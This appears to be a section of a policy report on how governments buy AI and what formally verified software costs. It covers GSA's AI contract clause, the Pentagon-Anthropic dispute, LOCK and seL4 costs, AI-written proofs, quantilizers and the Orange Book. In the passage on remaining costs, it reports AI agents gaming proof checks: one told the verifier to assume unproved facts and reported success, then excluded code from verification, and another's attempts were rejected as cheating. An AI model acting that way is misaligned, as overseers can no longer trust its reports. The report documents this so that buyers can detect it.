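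The June 2026 executive order calls for a "voluntary framework" that gives the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaims any licensing requirement. Lawfare's October analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, nevertheless describes the result as licensing in practice. Also in June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on July 1. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

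The order concerns the release of models to everyone, so it is not a purchasing rule, although Tillipman has warned that agencies could make participation a condition of sale. It also would not help much with a safety guarantee, because thirty days is enough time to test whether a model helps with cyberattacks or weapons, but not to build a world model and a proof for a general assistant. In early November, according to The Information, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, and a contracting officer could hardly give credit for an evaluation without knowing what it measured.

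### GSA's clause, from draft to policy

The most detailed set of terms is GSA's clause 552.239-7001. GSA runs the Multiple Award Schedule, a large catalogue of standing contracts from which agencies order, so a clause added there can apply to many purchases. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) called the March draft the most comprehensive attempt yet to define what contractors owe the government when they use AI on a federal contract. The law firm also noted that the draft came just after the government's public break with Anthropic.

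GSA's draft *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) included a licence for the government to use a supplier's AI "for any lawful Government purpose". It also banned refusals by the AI, which civil-liberties groups opposed, but did not require the supplier to retrain the model to comply.

The same draft contained several terms that a safety-minded buyer would want. A system that reasoned in steps or looked up information had to summarize what it did between the request and the answer, including which model handled the request and why. Suppliers had to make reasonable efforts to give agencies 30 days with a major new version before it replaced the old one, and 15 days with a minor one. The government could run its own automated tests on the working system at any time, using tools the supplier had to provide. But it did not have to disclose those tests, so a supplier might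 not have learned why its system failed.

GSA published a second draft on June 17. The notice announcing it, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), left open whether GSA would act through a deviation, formal rulemaking or both. The main retreat, explained in Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), was that the government could now use the model only for the purposes and within the scope of the contract or order. The new draft also said that suppliers need not disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets. This protection is reasonable for a language model, but it would have been another obstacle to inspecting the scheduler's gate.

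Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reported that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still had major problems with the revised clause's political-neutrality terms and its possible exclusion of open-source AI. Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule.

GSA issued the final text of the clause as a class deviation at the end of September. Contracting officers could use it immediately, and it took effect on October 19. The clause is already policy, although formal rulemaking has yet to come. GSA planned to add it to the Multiple Award Schedule on November 6.

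The table shows how some of the terms changed:

| Term | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI capabilities in general | Language models that process government data | The same, if the language model is a material feature of the purchase |
| Accuracy | "Commercial efforts" to follow principles that include truthfulness | Supplier must ensure that the model follows them | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
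| Foreign AI | Banned | Supplier must maximize use of U.S.-controlled models | Foreign-control duties need not pass down to suppliers of fully open models |
| Suspension | Until the supplier fixes the problem | The same | At any time |
| Supplier's liability for removal costs | Reasonable costs | Capped, after written notice and a chance to fix the problem | At most 25 percent of the affected order |

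### What the final clause gives a buyer

**Accuracy.** The supplier must use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the model to answer factual questions accurately and objectively. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement had requested a standard close to this one in place of "must be truthful". The duty to acknowledge uncertainty may be stricter. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (K. Sophie Will, 2026) quotes text saying that the supplier "must acknowledge uncertainty" where reliable information is incomplete, and it is not clear that "reasonable efforts" softens that part of the sentence.

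**Notice of weaker guardrails.** The supplier has seven calendar days to report a material change that weakens safety guardrails or behavioural constraints, increases bias, or makes answers less truthful. The change can do harm before the notice arrives. For example, the flight agency could fly a week's plan before learning that the supplier had loosened a limit. The supplier is also the first to judge which changes are material.

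The government "reserves the right" to run automated assessments of bias, truthfulness, safety and anything else it chooses, but it has no duty to do so, and the quoted terms set no pass mark. If tests showed that the scheduler broke a fuel limit in one plan out of 10,000, the agency could not tell from this clause whether the product had failed, so it would have to put the limit in its own order.

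The government may suspend its use of the model at any time. This is probably the clause's strongest safety term, because an agency no longer needs to point to an unsolved performance problem and can act on a suspicion before investigating it. The flight agency could suspend the tool only if it still had enough dispatchers to plan the flights by hand, and it would want the contract to specify who pays while the tool is off.

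The same powers can serve other ends, since the government may also test for "unsolicited ideological content". *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reports that Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation does not know exactly what the phrase means and worries that officials could use it to reject suppliers whose content they dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology sees a similar but smaller risk in the accuracy duty, but thinks the shorter final text leaves less room for political use than the drafts did. A written safety specification would be harder to misuse in this way, because a supplier could show that its product met the stated limit.

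According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), a contractor must also make its best efforts to vet its AI subcontractors, pass the clause on to those that do the main AI work on government data, and report a material violation within 72 hours. The clause overrides conflicting terms in a supplier's own policies and user agreements. Nvidia had argued that duties should depend on who handles the data rather than who built the model, and the final text largely takes that approach. GSA changed its terms most where companies said they could not comply. A requirement for a safety certificate that few companies can produce would come under the same pressure, and it would be worth very little if it were weakened to "reasonable efforts to prove" safety.

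The clause covers language models, chatbots, agents and similar products, so much of the software that can be verified today falls outside it. If the flight scheduler used a conventional planning program, none of the clause's terms would apply, and the agency would have to write its own on notice, testing and suspension. With a language model instead, the clause would provide basic rights, and the agency could add the gate and certificate as requirements of the order.

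### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The dispute over "any lawful purpose" started at the Pentagon. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused. In early 2026, the president told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that allows the department to exclude a supplier from its contracts.

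On weapons, Anthropic mainly argued that current models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person in control. On surveillance, it argued that AI can assemble scattered personal data into a detailed picture of someone's life, and that the law has not yet adapted to this. The department replied that the law already limits what it may do, and that the government and its commanders have the authority to choose among lawful missions. It did not want to depend on a contractor that might object in the middle of an operation.

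In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on September 25 a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported. The ruling was still in place in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

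Better evidence could settle only part of this dispute. If the worry is that a weapon will misidentify its targets, a buyer and a supplier can at least discuss an acceptable error rate and how to show that the system meets it. But no test or proof could settle the disagreement about surveillance, because Anthropic objects to a surveillance tool even if it works perfectly.

Verified safety would meet one of the government's concerns, because a buyer that holds a fixed version of the software, with a fingerprint, knows that the supplier has not changed it. The flight agency would also set the limits on the product itself, whereas Anthropic's terms imposed the supplier's limits on the customer. Officials are much less likely to resent a rule on crew rest that they wrote themselves. The conflict would return if a supplier added limits of its own, such as a gate that rejected flights for certain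 missions. A company watching this case would reasonably conclude that it can lose federal business by insisting on such limits, but it has less reason to fear offering proof that its product follows the limits an agency has asked for.

### What agencies have been paying

Federal prices for general AI tools have been a poor guide to what safety evidence would cost. In August 2025 OpenAI offered ChatGPT to federal agencies for $1 per agency for a year, through GSA's OneGov programme, which negotiates prices for the whole government. Anthropic matched the price and extended the offer to Congress and the courts. Google then asked for 47 cents per agency, and xAI for 42 cents over 18 months. The companies were selling below cost to win users who might later become ordinary customers.

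An agency that took $1 as the normal price would think any verified product far too expensive. Suppose an agency with 10,000 staff can buy an ordinary assistant for $1 in the first year and $20 per person per month after that, or $2.4 million a year. Suppose also that a verified assistant, if one existed, would cost $3 million a year. The premium would be almost $3 million in the first year and $600,000 in each later year. Over three years the agency would pay $4.2 million extra, of which $2.4 million comes from the introductory discount on the ordinary assistant.

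The deals are also hard to reconcile with OMB's advice. The April 2025 purchasing memo suggests that agencies favour suppliers with uniform, public prices, and it lists exclusive discounts among the arrangements that push spending towards one vendor. Staff who have spent a year building their work around a nearly free tool will not want to switch, even if a competitor offers better evidence of safety.

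More recent terms look closer to ordinary discounts, though the evidence is thin. *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business* (Konkel, 2026) describes an October agreement in which a Maryland company offers significant discounts on software licences and pilot projects until September 30, 2028. One small supplier's contract does not show what the leading developers now charge. But a discount that lasts nearly two years gives an agency a steadier basis for comparison than a token price that ends after one. A paid pilot is also a sensible way to test whether a supplier can produce a certificate.

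### Chinese models and California's order

Lawmakers have recently focused more on where a model comes from than on what anyone can prove about it. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies that build on Chinese models with downloadable weights. According to The Record, the chairs see a security risk and want to bar such models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The fiscal 2026 defence act had already required the Pentagon to remove AI made by the Chinese company DeepSeek. GSA's clause is milder and relaxes the foreign-control duties for models whose code, training data and weights are all public, but not for models with only public weights.

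A model's origin is easy to write into a contract and fairly easy to check, which partly explains the appeal of origin requirements. Origin is a rough substitute for evidence about how the model behaves. The scheduler's gate would reject an overloaded aircraft whether the planning model came from China or the United States. But it would not detect the model secretly sending cargo records abroad unless the specification covered network traffic, so an agency might reasonably want both an origin requirement and a gate.

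California took a different route in March 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order giving state agencies about four months to recommend new certifications for AI suppliers. Companies would attest to and explain their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights violations. Under the order, the state must also make its own assessment when the federal government designates a company a supply-chain risk, so a designation like Anthropic's would not necessarily exclude a supplier from state contracts. The certifications would be signed statements by the sellers, which would give the state grounds for enforcement if they proved false but leave the checking until after the purchase.

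## How large the price premium would be

In the flight example, the verified tool costs 26 percent more than the ordinary one. That figure comes from LOCK, a secure operating system that the U.S. government commissioned in 1987. LOCK is probably the best-measured case of how much high assurance adds to the cost of developing software. Other projects give very different figures, mostly because they proved different things. AI has recently made proofs much cheaper to write, but it has helped less with deciding what to prove.

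### What high assurance added to the cost of LOCK

LOCK, the Logical Coprocessing Kernel, was designed to let people with different security clearances share a computer without leaking secrets to each other. Its developers aimed for A1, the government's highest computer security rating, which required formal verification of the design. Honeywell began the work and in 1989 spun the team off as Secure Computing Corporation. By 1992 the project had cost about $23 million.

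Defence contractors have to account for their employees' hours, so LOCK left unusually good records. Staff logged their time against more than 300 tasks, and government auditors reviewed the system. Smith (2001), in *Cost Profile of a Highly Assured, Secure Operating System*, sorted the tasks into ordinary development and extra work for high assurance:

| Part of the project | Ordinary hours | Extra hours | Increase |
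|---|---|---|---|
| Security-critical software | 64,448 | 37,581 | 58% |
| Encryption software | 19,490 | 6,582 | 34% |
| Everything else | 83,290 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 167,228 | 44,163 | 26% |

The extra hours on the security-critical software went into writing formal specifications, proving that the design obeyed the security policy, and comparing the specifications with the code. The encryption software needed a separate government approval, which relied on detailed requirements and design reasoning instead of proofs.

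The premium was 26 percent for the whole project rather than 58 percent because most of the project needed no formal work. A buyer can lower the premium in the same way by requiring formal work on only a small part of a system. If the scheduler's gate took a tenth of the development hours, a 58 percent increase in its cost would raise the cost of the whole system by about 6 percent.

These figures reliably record what one team spent on tasks it had labelled as assurance. They are weaker evidence of what LOCK would have cost without those tasks, because nobody built that version. Formal specifications may have reduced or increased programmers' rework. Smith thinks 58 percent is somewhat too high for the critical software, because the ordinary hours leave out that software's share of system engineering and testing.

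But the figure is too low as the price of a full A1 system. The team proved properties of the design but not of the source code, because the code-level specifications were too complex for the tools of the late 1980s. It compared specifications with code for only part of the system. It also never completed the A1 evaluation, which was too risky for the young company. Evaluation alone can be expensive. *TCSEC* (Smith 2013), a talk looking back on the project, cites a 2006 government report in which even a moderate security evaluation cost $150,000 to $350,000 and took 9 to 25 months.

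Roger Schell, a veteran of A1 development, told Smith that the LOCK numbers looked completely different from those of other A1 projects, and concluded that the LOCK team had not followed the process correctly. Smith rejects this, noting that Schell had no supporting documents. Without published records from the other projects, LOCK remains a single case.

### What the money bought

Formal work found 68 percent of the flaws the team detected in LOCK's multi-level security, which keeps data at different classifications apart. It took 47 percent of the hours that Smith counts as flaw-finding effort. Integration and testing found 11 percent of the flaws and took 34 percent of the hours.

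This comparison overstates the value of the proofs, because the team tested LOCK only lightly. When the same company later tested a successor product systematically, it found numerous flaws in the same security mechanisms. A buyer also cannot keep the efficient steps and drop the others. The proofs found a quarter of the flaws in only 8 percent of the hours, but they required the specifications, which took 27 percent.

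The successor, the Standard Mail Guard, passed email between secret and unclassified military networks. Over 90 days, its developers found about 205 flaws, of which 24 concerned multi-level security. Smith writes in the abstract that formal assurance could have detected only 14 percent of the flaws, although 24 out of 205 is closer to 12 percent. The assurance team found 39 flaws, or 19 percent, because it sometimes noticed problems it was not looking for.

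The 68 percent is a share of the security flaws in LOCK, while the 14 percent is a share of everything that went wrong in the Mail Guard, so the two figures do not conflict. Neither measures harm, and a single leak of military secrets could matter more than a hundred crashes. Nobody knows how many of the flaws found by proof would have escaped good testing.

Still, a system that protects secrets must also run reliably. LOCK was too unreliable for serious work, and about half the effort of turning it into the Mail Guard went into reliability and performance. The guard's first formal analysis was also nearly irrelevant to its job, because the mail software bypassed the mechanism that the proofs covered. The developers fixed this in later releases by extending the formal policy to the guard itself. An agency could make the same mistake with the scheduler if it paid for a flawless proof about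 crew rest when most of the danger came from bad weather.

Slow development also hurt LOCK. Its designers had planned for many users sharing one large computer through text terminals, but by the time the follow-on work ended in 1991, military offices were buying networked PCs.

### The seL4 kernel and avionics software

Proving the code itself costs much more than proving the design. The usual example is seL4, the operating-system kernel used in the HACMS helicopter. Verifying its 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years, according to Ammann's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* in SoTA Letters. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) gives 20 person-years for 8,700 lines, with 200,000 lines of proof. The two accounts probably count different stages of the work.

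At 1,800 working hours a year, either figure comes to between 4 and 5.5 hours per line. LOCK's formal work took about 20 minutes per line of security-critical code. The projects counted lines differently, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is more than tenfold. An agency that asks for "formal verification" without saying whether it means the design or the code could therefore receive bids that differ by a factor of ten.

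Even at seL4's cost per line, verification can be affordable if the verified part is small. If the scheduler's gate had 5,000 lines and a person-year cost $250,000, a proof at seL4's rate of 27 person-years per 9,300 lines would cost about $3.6 million, or $0.7 million a year over five years. The world model would cost extra.

Hilderman's *DO-178C Costs Versus Benefits* estimates that DO-178C, the standard for software on board aircraft, adds 25 to 40 percent to initial software engineering costs, compared with 20 to 40 percent for the previous version, DO-178B. Hilderman's company sells training and advice on meeting the standard, so he has a reason to present the cost as manageable. He also claims that products developed under the standard have 80 to 90 percent fewer returns.

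Hilderman's numbers aren't very consistent. DO-178C grades software from level E, the least critical, to level A. He puts level D at 15 percent above the cost of good financial or consumer software, and level C at 35 percent above level D. That makes level C about 55 percent more expensive than the baseline, already above his range of 25 to 40 percent. He considers the step from level B to level A minor for software, because most of the extra reliability has to come from duplicate hardware. Most of the DO-178C premium pays for detailed requirements, reviews and tests, so it is a reasonable guide to the price of disciplined engineering but not to the price of a proof.

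If the supplier's price rises in proportion to its development costs, these cases imply the following premiums on a $10 million tool:

| Basis of the estimate | Yearly price premium |
|---|---|
| LOCK, all high-assurance work (26%) | $2.6 million |
| LOCK's 58%, applied to a gate that takes a tenth of development | $0.6 million |
| Hilderman's range for DO-178C (25–40%) | $2.5–4.0 million |
| seL4's effort per line, for a 5,000-line gate over five years | $0.7 million |

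These are estimates of the supplier's costs, and a supplier with no competitors could charge more. But development is only part of what a customer pays for, and the supplier has to write most of the proof only once. If two agencies shared the gate in the last row, each would pay about $0.4 million a year.

### How far AI has cut the cost of proofs

AI may make proofs cheap to produce. A proof checker rejects invalid proofs, so an AI can try repeatedly without a person reading its failures. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this makes proof-writing one of the best uses of language models and will change the economics of verification.

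AI has already made it cheap to verify some small programs. *Towards Automated Formal Verification of Backend Systems with LLMs* (2025) reports proving over half the theorems about some web services, at an average of $2.19 for each programming interface in one of them. *Formally Verified Code Synthesis for Structured Data Translation* (2026) used AI to write programs that convert medical data from one format to another. Only 37 percent of the programs passed verification, but the first success took an average of about ten minutes and 18 cents' worth of computing. Failed attempts cost so little that the success rate matters mainly because some problems may never be solved.

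Success rates vary widely with the task. On a 2025 benchmark that Ammann cites in SoTA Letters, AI models given a specification wrote verified code for 82 percent of tasks in one proof language, 44 percent in another and 27 percent in a third. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026) reports that two freely downloadable models reached 82 and 91 percent. Those percentages match 9 and 10 successes out of 11, so they may rest on very few problems. The paper also suggests a cost reduction of several thousandfold compared with human experts.

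*VeriContest* (2026), which uses problems from programming competitions, reports less encouraging results. The best model, GPT-5.5, wrote correct code for 97.5 percent of the problems and a correct specification for 57 percent. When it had both the specification and the code, it found a proof for 14 percent. It did all three for only 6.8 percent of the problems.

Larger programs are harder to verify because their proofs depend on each other. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on writing and verifying 43 software projects against specifications that people had reviewed. The best agent proved 87 percent of the specifications but finished only 27 of the projects within the 90-minute limit. The number of finished projects should matter more to a buyer, since the unproved specifications were mostly the hardest ones and any of them could hide a real bug. The tests used GPT-5.5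 and Claude models from mid-2026, which newer models have since overtaken.

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) gives the most useful figures on labour. Philipp, who works for the German security company secunet, supervised AI agents that wrote and verified security software, and wrote none of the code or proofs himself. Three of the modules together took about 16 hours of his time and €150 in AI fees. One of them, an encryption scheme, took about six hours of supervision, while a junior developer needed six weeks for similar work. That is 40 times less labour, or about 20 times less once he counts review and preparing instructions for the agents.

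Philipp calls this single comparison illustrative. The guarantee was also modest, because the agents proved that none of the three modules would fail with errors such as overflows, but not that the modules computed the right answer. LOCK and seL4 aimed at stronger properties, so their costs might not fall by the same factor.

By autumn, AI was proving properties of software already in use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, which also uncovered bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs cover 239 entry points to that code, for inputs under 64 megabytes on a modelled computer, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Kohli and Chaudhuri's *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with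 Gemini* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's agents verified the core cryptography of the messaging app Signal, down to the machine instructions, with over three million lines of proof, 15 times the length of the seL4 proof.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote a computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days, working largely on its own. In 2024, mathematicians had begun a multi-year project to do the same. Length is a poor measure of difficulty, but it no longer makes sense to assume that a proof about a few thousand lines of code must take a team of specialists several years.

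### The costs that remain

One kind of specification could serve all 123 of Anthropic's libraries, because "this program does not crash" means much the same thing for each of them. The flight scheduler needs its own specification of crew rest and fuel reserves, and its own world model.

Tolmach and Klaus argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that the bottleneck has moved from proofs to specifications, models and the choice of assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, but Philipp's experience supports their claim. One of his agents swapped two fields in the formula for a session key. Every proof succeeded because no specification covered the order of the fields, and the error appeared only when the software tried to exchange encrypted data with another program. In the encryption scheme, the agent used a setting that was correct only for the smallest version, and standard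 test cases for the larger versions caught the mistake.

People make such mistakes too. Ye and colleagues reviewed every specification by hand and still found errors later, when they let the agents prove that a specification was impossible to satisfy. Before publishing its requirements, an agency could cheaply run a similar check by asking an AI to try to prove that they contradict each other.

Someone also has to check that the AI has proved what it was supposed to prove. When one of Philipp's agents could not complete some proofs, it told the verifier to assume the missing facts and reported success. After he banned this, the agent excluded sections of code from verification instead. In Vero, 14 percent of the best agent's remaining failures were attempts that the graders rejected as cheating. A proof checker may accept an unproved assumption, so a buyer needs a list of every assumption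 and every part of the code that the proof leaves out.

The checker itself can have flaws. Lean, the language that Google DeepMind and Anthropic used for the Signal and Fermat proofs, relies on a small core program to decide whether a proof is valid. In 2026 AI agents helped find errors in that program that could have let a false proof through. In response, Lean now comes with four additional checkers, including one that Claude wrote and proved consistent under heavy human supervision (de Moura, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, 2026). That checker can check Lean's whole library of mathematics in about 100 seconds, so an agency could run all five at almost no cost. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians, recommends further tests before anyone relies on AI-written Lean code, and notes that in many cases nobody has yet done them systematically.

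LOCK's records give a rough idea of how much these remaining tasks limit the savings. Its formal work took 37,581 hours, including 21,635 spent on specifications and on lemmas, which are intermediate steps that helped the prover. Lemmas made up 61 percent of the formal text. If the 21,635 hours were split in the same proportion, the specifications took about 8,400 hours and the rest of the formal work, including the lemmas, took about 29,100.

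Suppose people still write and review specifications at the old pace, but AI makes everything else 30 times cheaper. The total falls to about 9,400 hours, and the cost increase for critical software drops from 58 percent to 15 percent. Even if proofs were free, the increase would be 13 percent. AI can also help draft specifications, but the VeriContest results suggest that people will have to correct many of the drafts.

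The cost of assurance can fall without lowering the percentage it adds. In this calculation, that cost drops by three quarters. If AI cut the cost of ordinary programming by the same proportion, assurance would again add 58 percent, although to a much smaller bill. An agency should therefore ask for the cost in dollars and in hours of expert review, because a percentage from 1992 may be badly wrong for a supplier whose programmers are mostly AI agents.

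For the scheduler, suppose five specialists spend a year on the specification and world model, and two keep them up to date for the next four years. At $250,000 per person-year, this comes to $3.25 million, or $650,000 a year over the five years. Cheap proofs would add little to this, so $2.6 million a year looks high as an estimate of the supplier's cost in late 2026. It may still be a realistic price if only one company can do the work.

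### What the buyer loses in performance

Verified software can run about as fast as ordinary software. The government asked for LOCK to run at 80 percent of the speed of a comparable ordinary system, and LOCK reached about 97 percent. The checker that Claude proved consistent executes 31 percent fewer instructions than Lean's official one. But agents in the Vero tests sometimes replaced an efficient algorithm with a simpler one that was easier to verify, so a buyer should include a speed requirement in the specification.

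With mild optimization, some loss is built in, because a quantilizer picks at random from the best fraction q of its trusted actions. How much it loses depends on how the scores are distributed. Suppose the trusted actions score anywhere from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely. The best fraction q then scores between 100(1 − q) and 100, and the quantilizer's average is the midpoint of that range:

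average score = 100(1 − q/2)

With q = 0.05 the average is 97.5, and with q = 0.01 it is 99.5. A random action from the trusted set would average 50, so at q = 0.05 the quantilizer keeps 95 percent of the possible improvement.

The same arithmetic works for flying costs. If the costs of the dispatchers' plans were spread evenly from the lowest possible to 20 percent above it, the plans chosen by a quantilizer with q = 0.05 would average 0.5 percent above the lowest. On a $400 million flying bill, that is $2 million a year. The verified tool's wider margins cost the same amount in the example, and an agency that wanted both safeguards might pay for both.

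The loss is much larger when a few actions score far above the rest. The table compares a quantilizer at q = 0.05 with a system that takes the best of a million actions from the same trusted set:

| Distribution of scores | Quantilizer's average | Average best of a million | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even, from 0 to 100 | 97.5 | 100 | 97.5% |
| Exponential, with a mean of 10 | 40 | 144 | 28% |
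| Heavy tail, starting at 10 | 89 | 17,700 | 0.5% |

In the exponential case, high scores become rarer at a steady rate, and the quantilizer averages 10(1 + ln(1/q)). In the heavy-tailed case, doubling the score makes it four times rarer, and the average is 20/√q. Lowering q to 0.0001 would raise that average from 89 to 2,000, but also raise the limit on expected harm from 20 times the trusted set's harm to 10,000 times.

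This helps explain why people disagree about mild optimization. A scheduler has little to gain from extreme plans, because every aircraft still has to burn enough fuel to reach its destination. A system that searches for new drugs may get most of its value from one discovery in a million, and quantilizing would lose most of that value, though some of it might only be a scoring error.

Even for the scheduler, the loss could exceed 0.5 percent, because a strong optimizer may find good plans that no dispatcher would draw up and that a quantilizer imitating dispatchers will miss. If those plans were 3 percent cheaper than the dispatchers' best, the quantilizer would cost about $14 million more a year than the unrestricted tool.

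### When the premium is worth paying

The verified scheduler's extra $2.6 million in price and $2 million in flying costs pay off if the tool reduces expected harm by more than $4.6 million a year. Expected harm is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size, so the break-even rule for a single kind of accident is:

(reduction in yearly probability) × (size of loss) > $4.6 million

For a loss of $460 million, the tool has to reduce the yearly probability by more than one percentage point, for instance from 1.5 percent to less than 0.5 percent. The required reduction depends heavily on the size of the loss:

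| Size of the loss | Reduction needed in yearly probability |
|---|---|
| $46 million | 10 percentage points |
| $460 million | 1 percentage point |
| $2.3 billion | 0.2 percentage points |

Under the rule, a certificate may not be worth buying even when the possible accident is terrible. If the ordinary tool has only a 0.6 percent chance each year of causing the $460 million loss, removing that risk saves an average of less than $2.8 million a year. The agency should then buy the ordinary tool, unless the certificate has other benefits such as fewer delays.

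Only the harm that the guarantee prevents should count toward justifying the premium. Suppose the ordinary tool causes $8 million of expected harm a year, but half of it comes from hazards that the specification leaves out. A perfect certificate would prevent at most $4 million a year, which is not enough. Adding a few well-chosen limits to the specification could make the premium worth paying at little extra cost.

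An agency that cannot estimate the probability of a crash may find it easier to start from breaches of its limits. Suppose the ordinary tool breaches a fuel or working-hours limit on one flight in 10,000, and the verified tool meets its cap of one in 100,000. Over 8,000 flights a year, the verified tool would prevent an average of 0.72 breaches, so the average breach would have to cost about $6.4 million to justify the premium. Most breaches do no damage, but the average would be that high if roughly one in 70 led to a $460 million loss. Accident investigators could at least discuss whether that rate is plausible.

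Delay raises the amount of harm the verified tool must prevent to be worth buying. If the ordinary tool would save the agency $1 million a month after its own cost is subtracted, and the verified one arrives six months later, the agency loses $6 million, or $1.2 million a year over five years. The verified tool then has to prevent $5.8 million of harm a year instead of $4.6 million. Cheaper proofs would lower this threshold, but even if the price premium fell from $2.6 million to $0.7 million, the threshold without any delay would still be $2.7 million, most of it from the extra cost of flying.

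A certificate that passes this test may still not be the best use of the money. The $4.6 million a year would pay for 23 more dispatchers at $200,000 each to check plans, or for much heavier testing of the ordinary tool. On the Mail Guard, the assurance team put in between a third and a half as much effort as the testers but found only a fifth of the flaws, though it was much better at finding the security flaws it was looking for. For the scheduler, proof makes most sense for limits where a breach could kill people and the required failure rate is too low for tests to confirm. Testing is probably the better way to find crashes.

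## What happened when governments required assured software before

Since the 1980s, governments have repeatedly tried to buy only software that came with strong evidence of safety or security. Suppliers mostly produced the evidence when officials insisted on it, and mostly gave up when officials accepted a cheaper alternative. There is much less evidence that the software became safer as a result.

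### The Orange Book

By 1970 the U.S. Air Force had a problem similar to that of the agency in the flight example. Its Military Airlift Command, which flew cargo and passengers for the armed services, wanted to handle its few secret missions on the same computers that staff without security clearances used for ordinary flights. Government advisers had concluded that no existing system could safely keep the two apart. The Air Force first planned to pay for research and then order secure computers to its own specification. In the late 1970s the Defense Department changed this plan so that it would publish criteria, computer makers would build commercial products to meet them, and government staff would evaluate the results (Lipner 2015, *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*).

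The criteria appeared in 1983 and became known as the Orange Book, after the colour of the cover. They sorted systems into classes, from D, for products with minimal protection, up to A1. The counts below add up Lipner's yearly figures, which include repeat evaluations of new versions:

| Class | Main requirement | Evaluations, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Users can control access to their files | 1 |
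| C2 | The same for each individual user, with a log of who did what | 32 |
| B1 | The system labels data by classification and enforces the labels | 28 |
| B2 | A formal model of the security policy and a more structured design | 6 |
| B3 | A convincing argument that the specification agrees with the model | 5 |
| A1 | Formal verification that the specification agrees with the model | 4 |

In a C2 system, the owner of a file decides who may read it. In a B1 system, a file might be labeled "secret", and the system stops programs from copying its contents into an unclassified file even if the user wants them to. A1 required the same functions as B3 but stronger evidence that they worked correctly.

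Even that evidence covered only the design, not the code. Robert Boyer and J Moore, who built automated theorem provers, called this a "travesty of mathematical proof", because a program may not do what its design requires. But Peter Neumann, a security researcher, thought proofs about code were irrelevant if the specification was wrong, and that finding flaws in the design would bring benefits sooner. MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997) report both views in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*.

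Some suppliers soon found that they had misjudged the requirements. An early draft had named IBM's access-control product RACF as a likely C2 system, but in 1984 it received only C1, apparently because it did not stop new files from containing data left over from deleted ones. IBM's engineers thought a fix would slow the product too much, although a competing product had one and passed.

Other disputes came from the wording of the criteria, which required controls on "named objects". The people who wrote them understood the phrase from years of working together, but the evaluators had to interpret it. Evaluators and suppliers argued over these questions in an online forum that collected more than 2,500 entries. One entry from 1988 defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". Evaluators also began to demand detailed design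 documents for C2 and B1 products, so suppliers hired people to write documents that their programmers never used. An agency that publishes a formal specification would avoid some of these arguments, but suppliers could still dispute what counts as an adequate world model.

The Orange Book's developers had expected suppliers to start at C2 and work their way up. By 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems, Multics and Honeywell's SCOMP, had passed at B2 or above. SCOMP had an A1 rating but sold fewer than 30 copies. When Honeywell planned a successor, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5 percent over B3, and the company dropped the formal work.

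Digital Equipment began planning an A1 system in 1981, had a prototype by 1984 and started full field tests in late 1989. By then many customers had moved from shared computers to workstations, the system did not support Ethernet networks, and export controls would have made it hard to sell even to NATO allies. Digital cancelled it in 1990. Lipner was the manager who made that decision, so his account of the weak market is first-hand, but he also had reason to justify the cancellation.

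The government was partly responsible for the weak market. Suppliers told MacKenzie and Pottinger that agencies put strong security requirements in solicitations and then waived or weakened them. The National Academies' *Why the Security Market Has Not Worked Well*, written around 1990, examined 30 federal solicitations from 1989. Five had no security requirements, and only 13 referred to the official standards. The Air Force dropped a C2 requirement for personal computers because nobody sold one that complied. Even the Military Airlift Command adopted an unevaluated database product designed for B1, and expected to use it for about a year before receiving any official opinion.

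A more modest policy worked better. In 1987, under the slogan "C2 by '92", a government committee directed agencies to use C2 systems by 1992 wherever several users shared a computer that held classified or sensitive information. The number of evaluations rose, although the busiest years were 1994 and 1995, after the deadline, when 28 of the 76 evaluations were finished. Most suppliers put their standard operating systems through C2, so a federal buyer could hardly find a commercial one that had not passed. C2 required features that suppliers could add to existing products, which was much easier than designing a new system around a proof.

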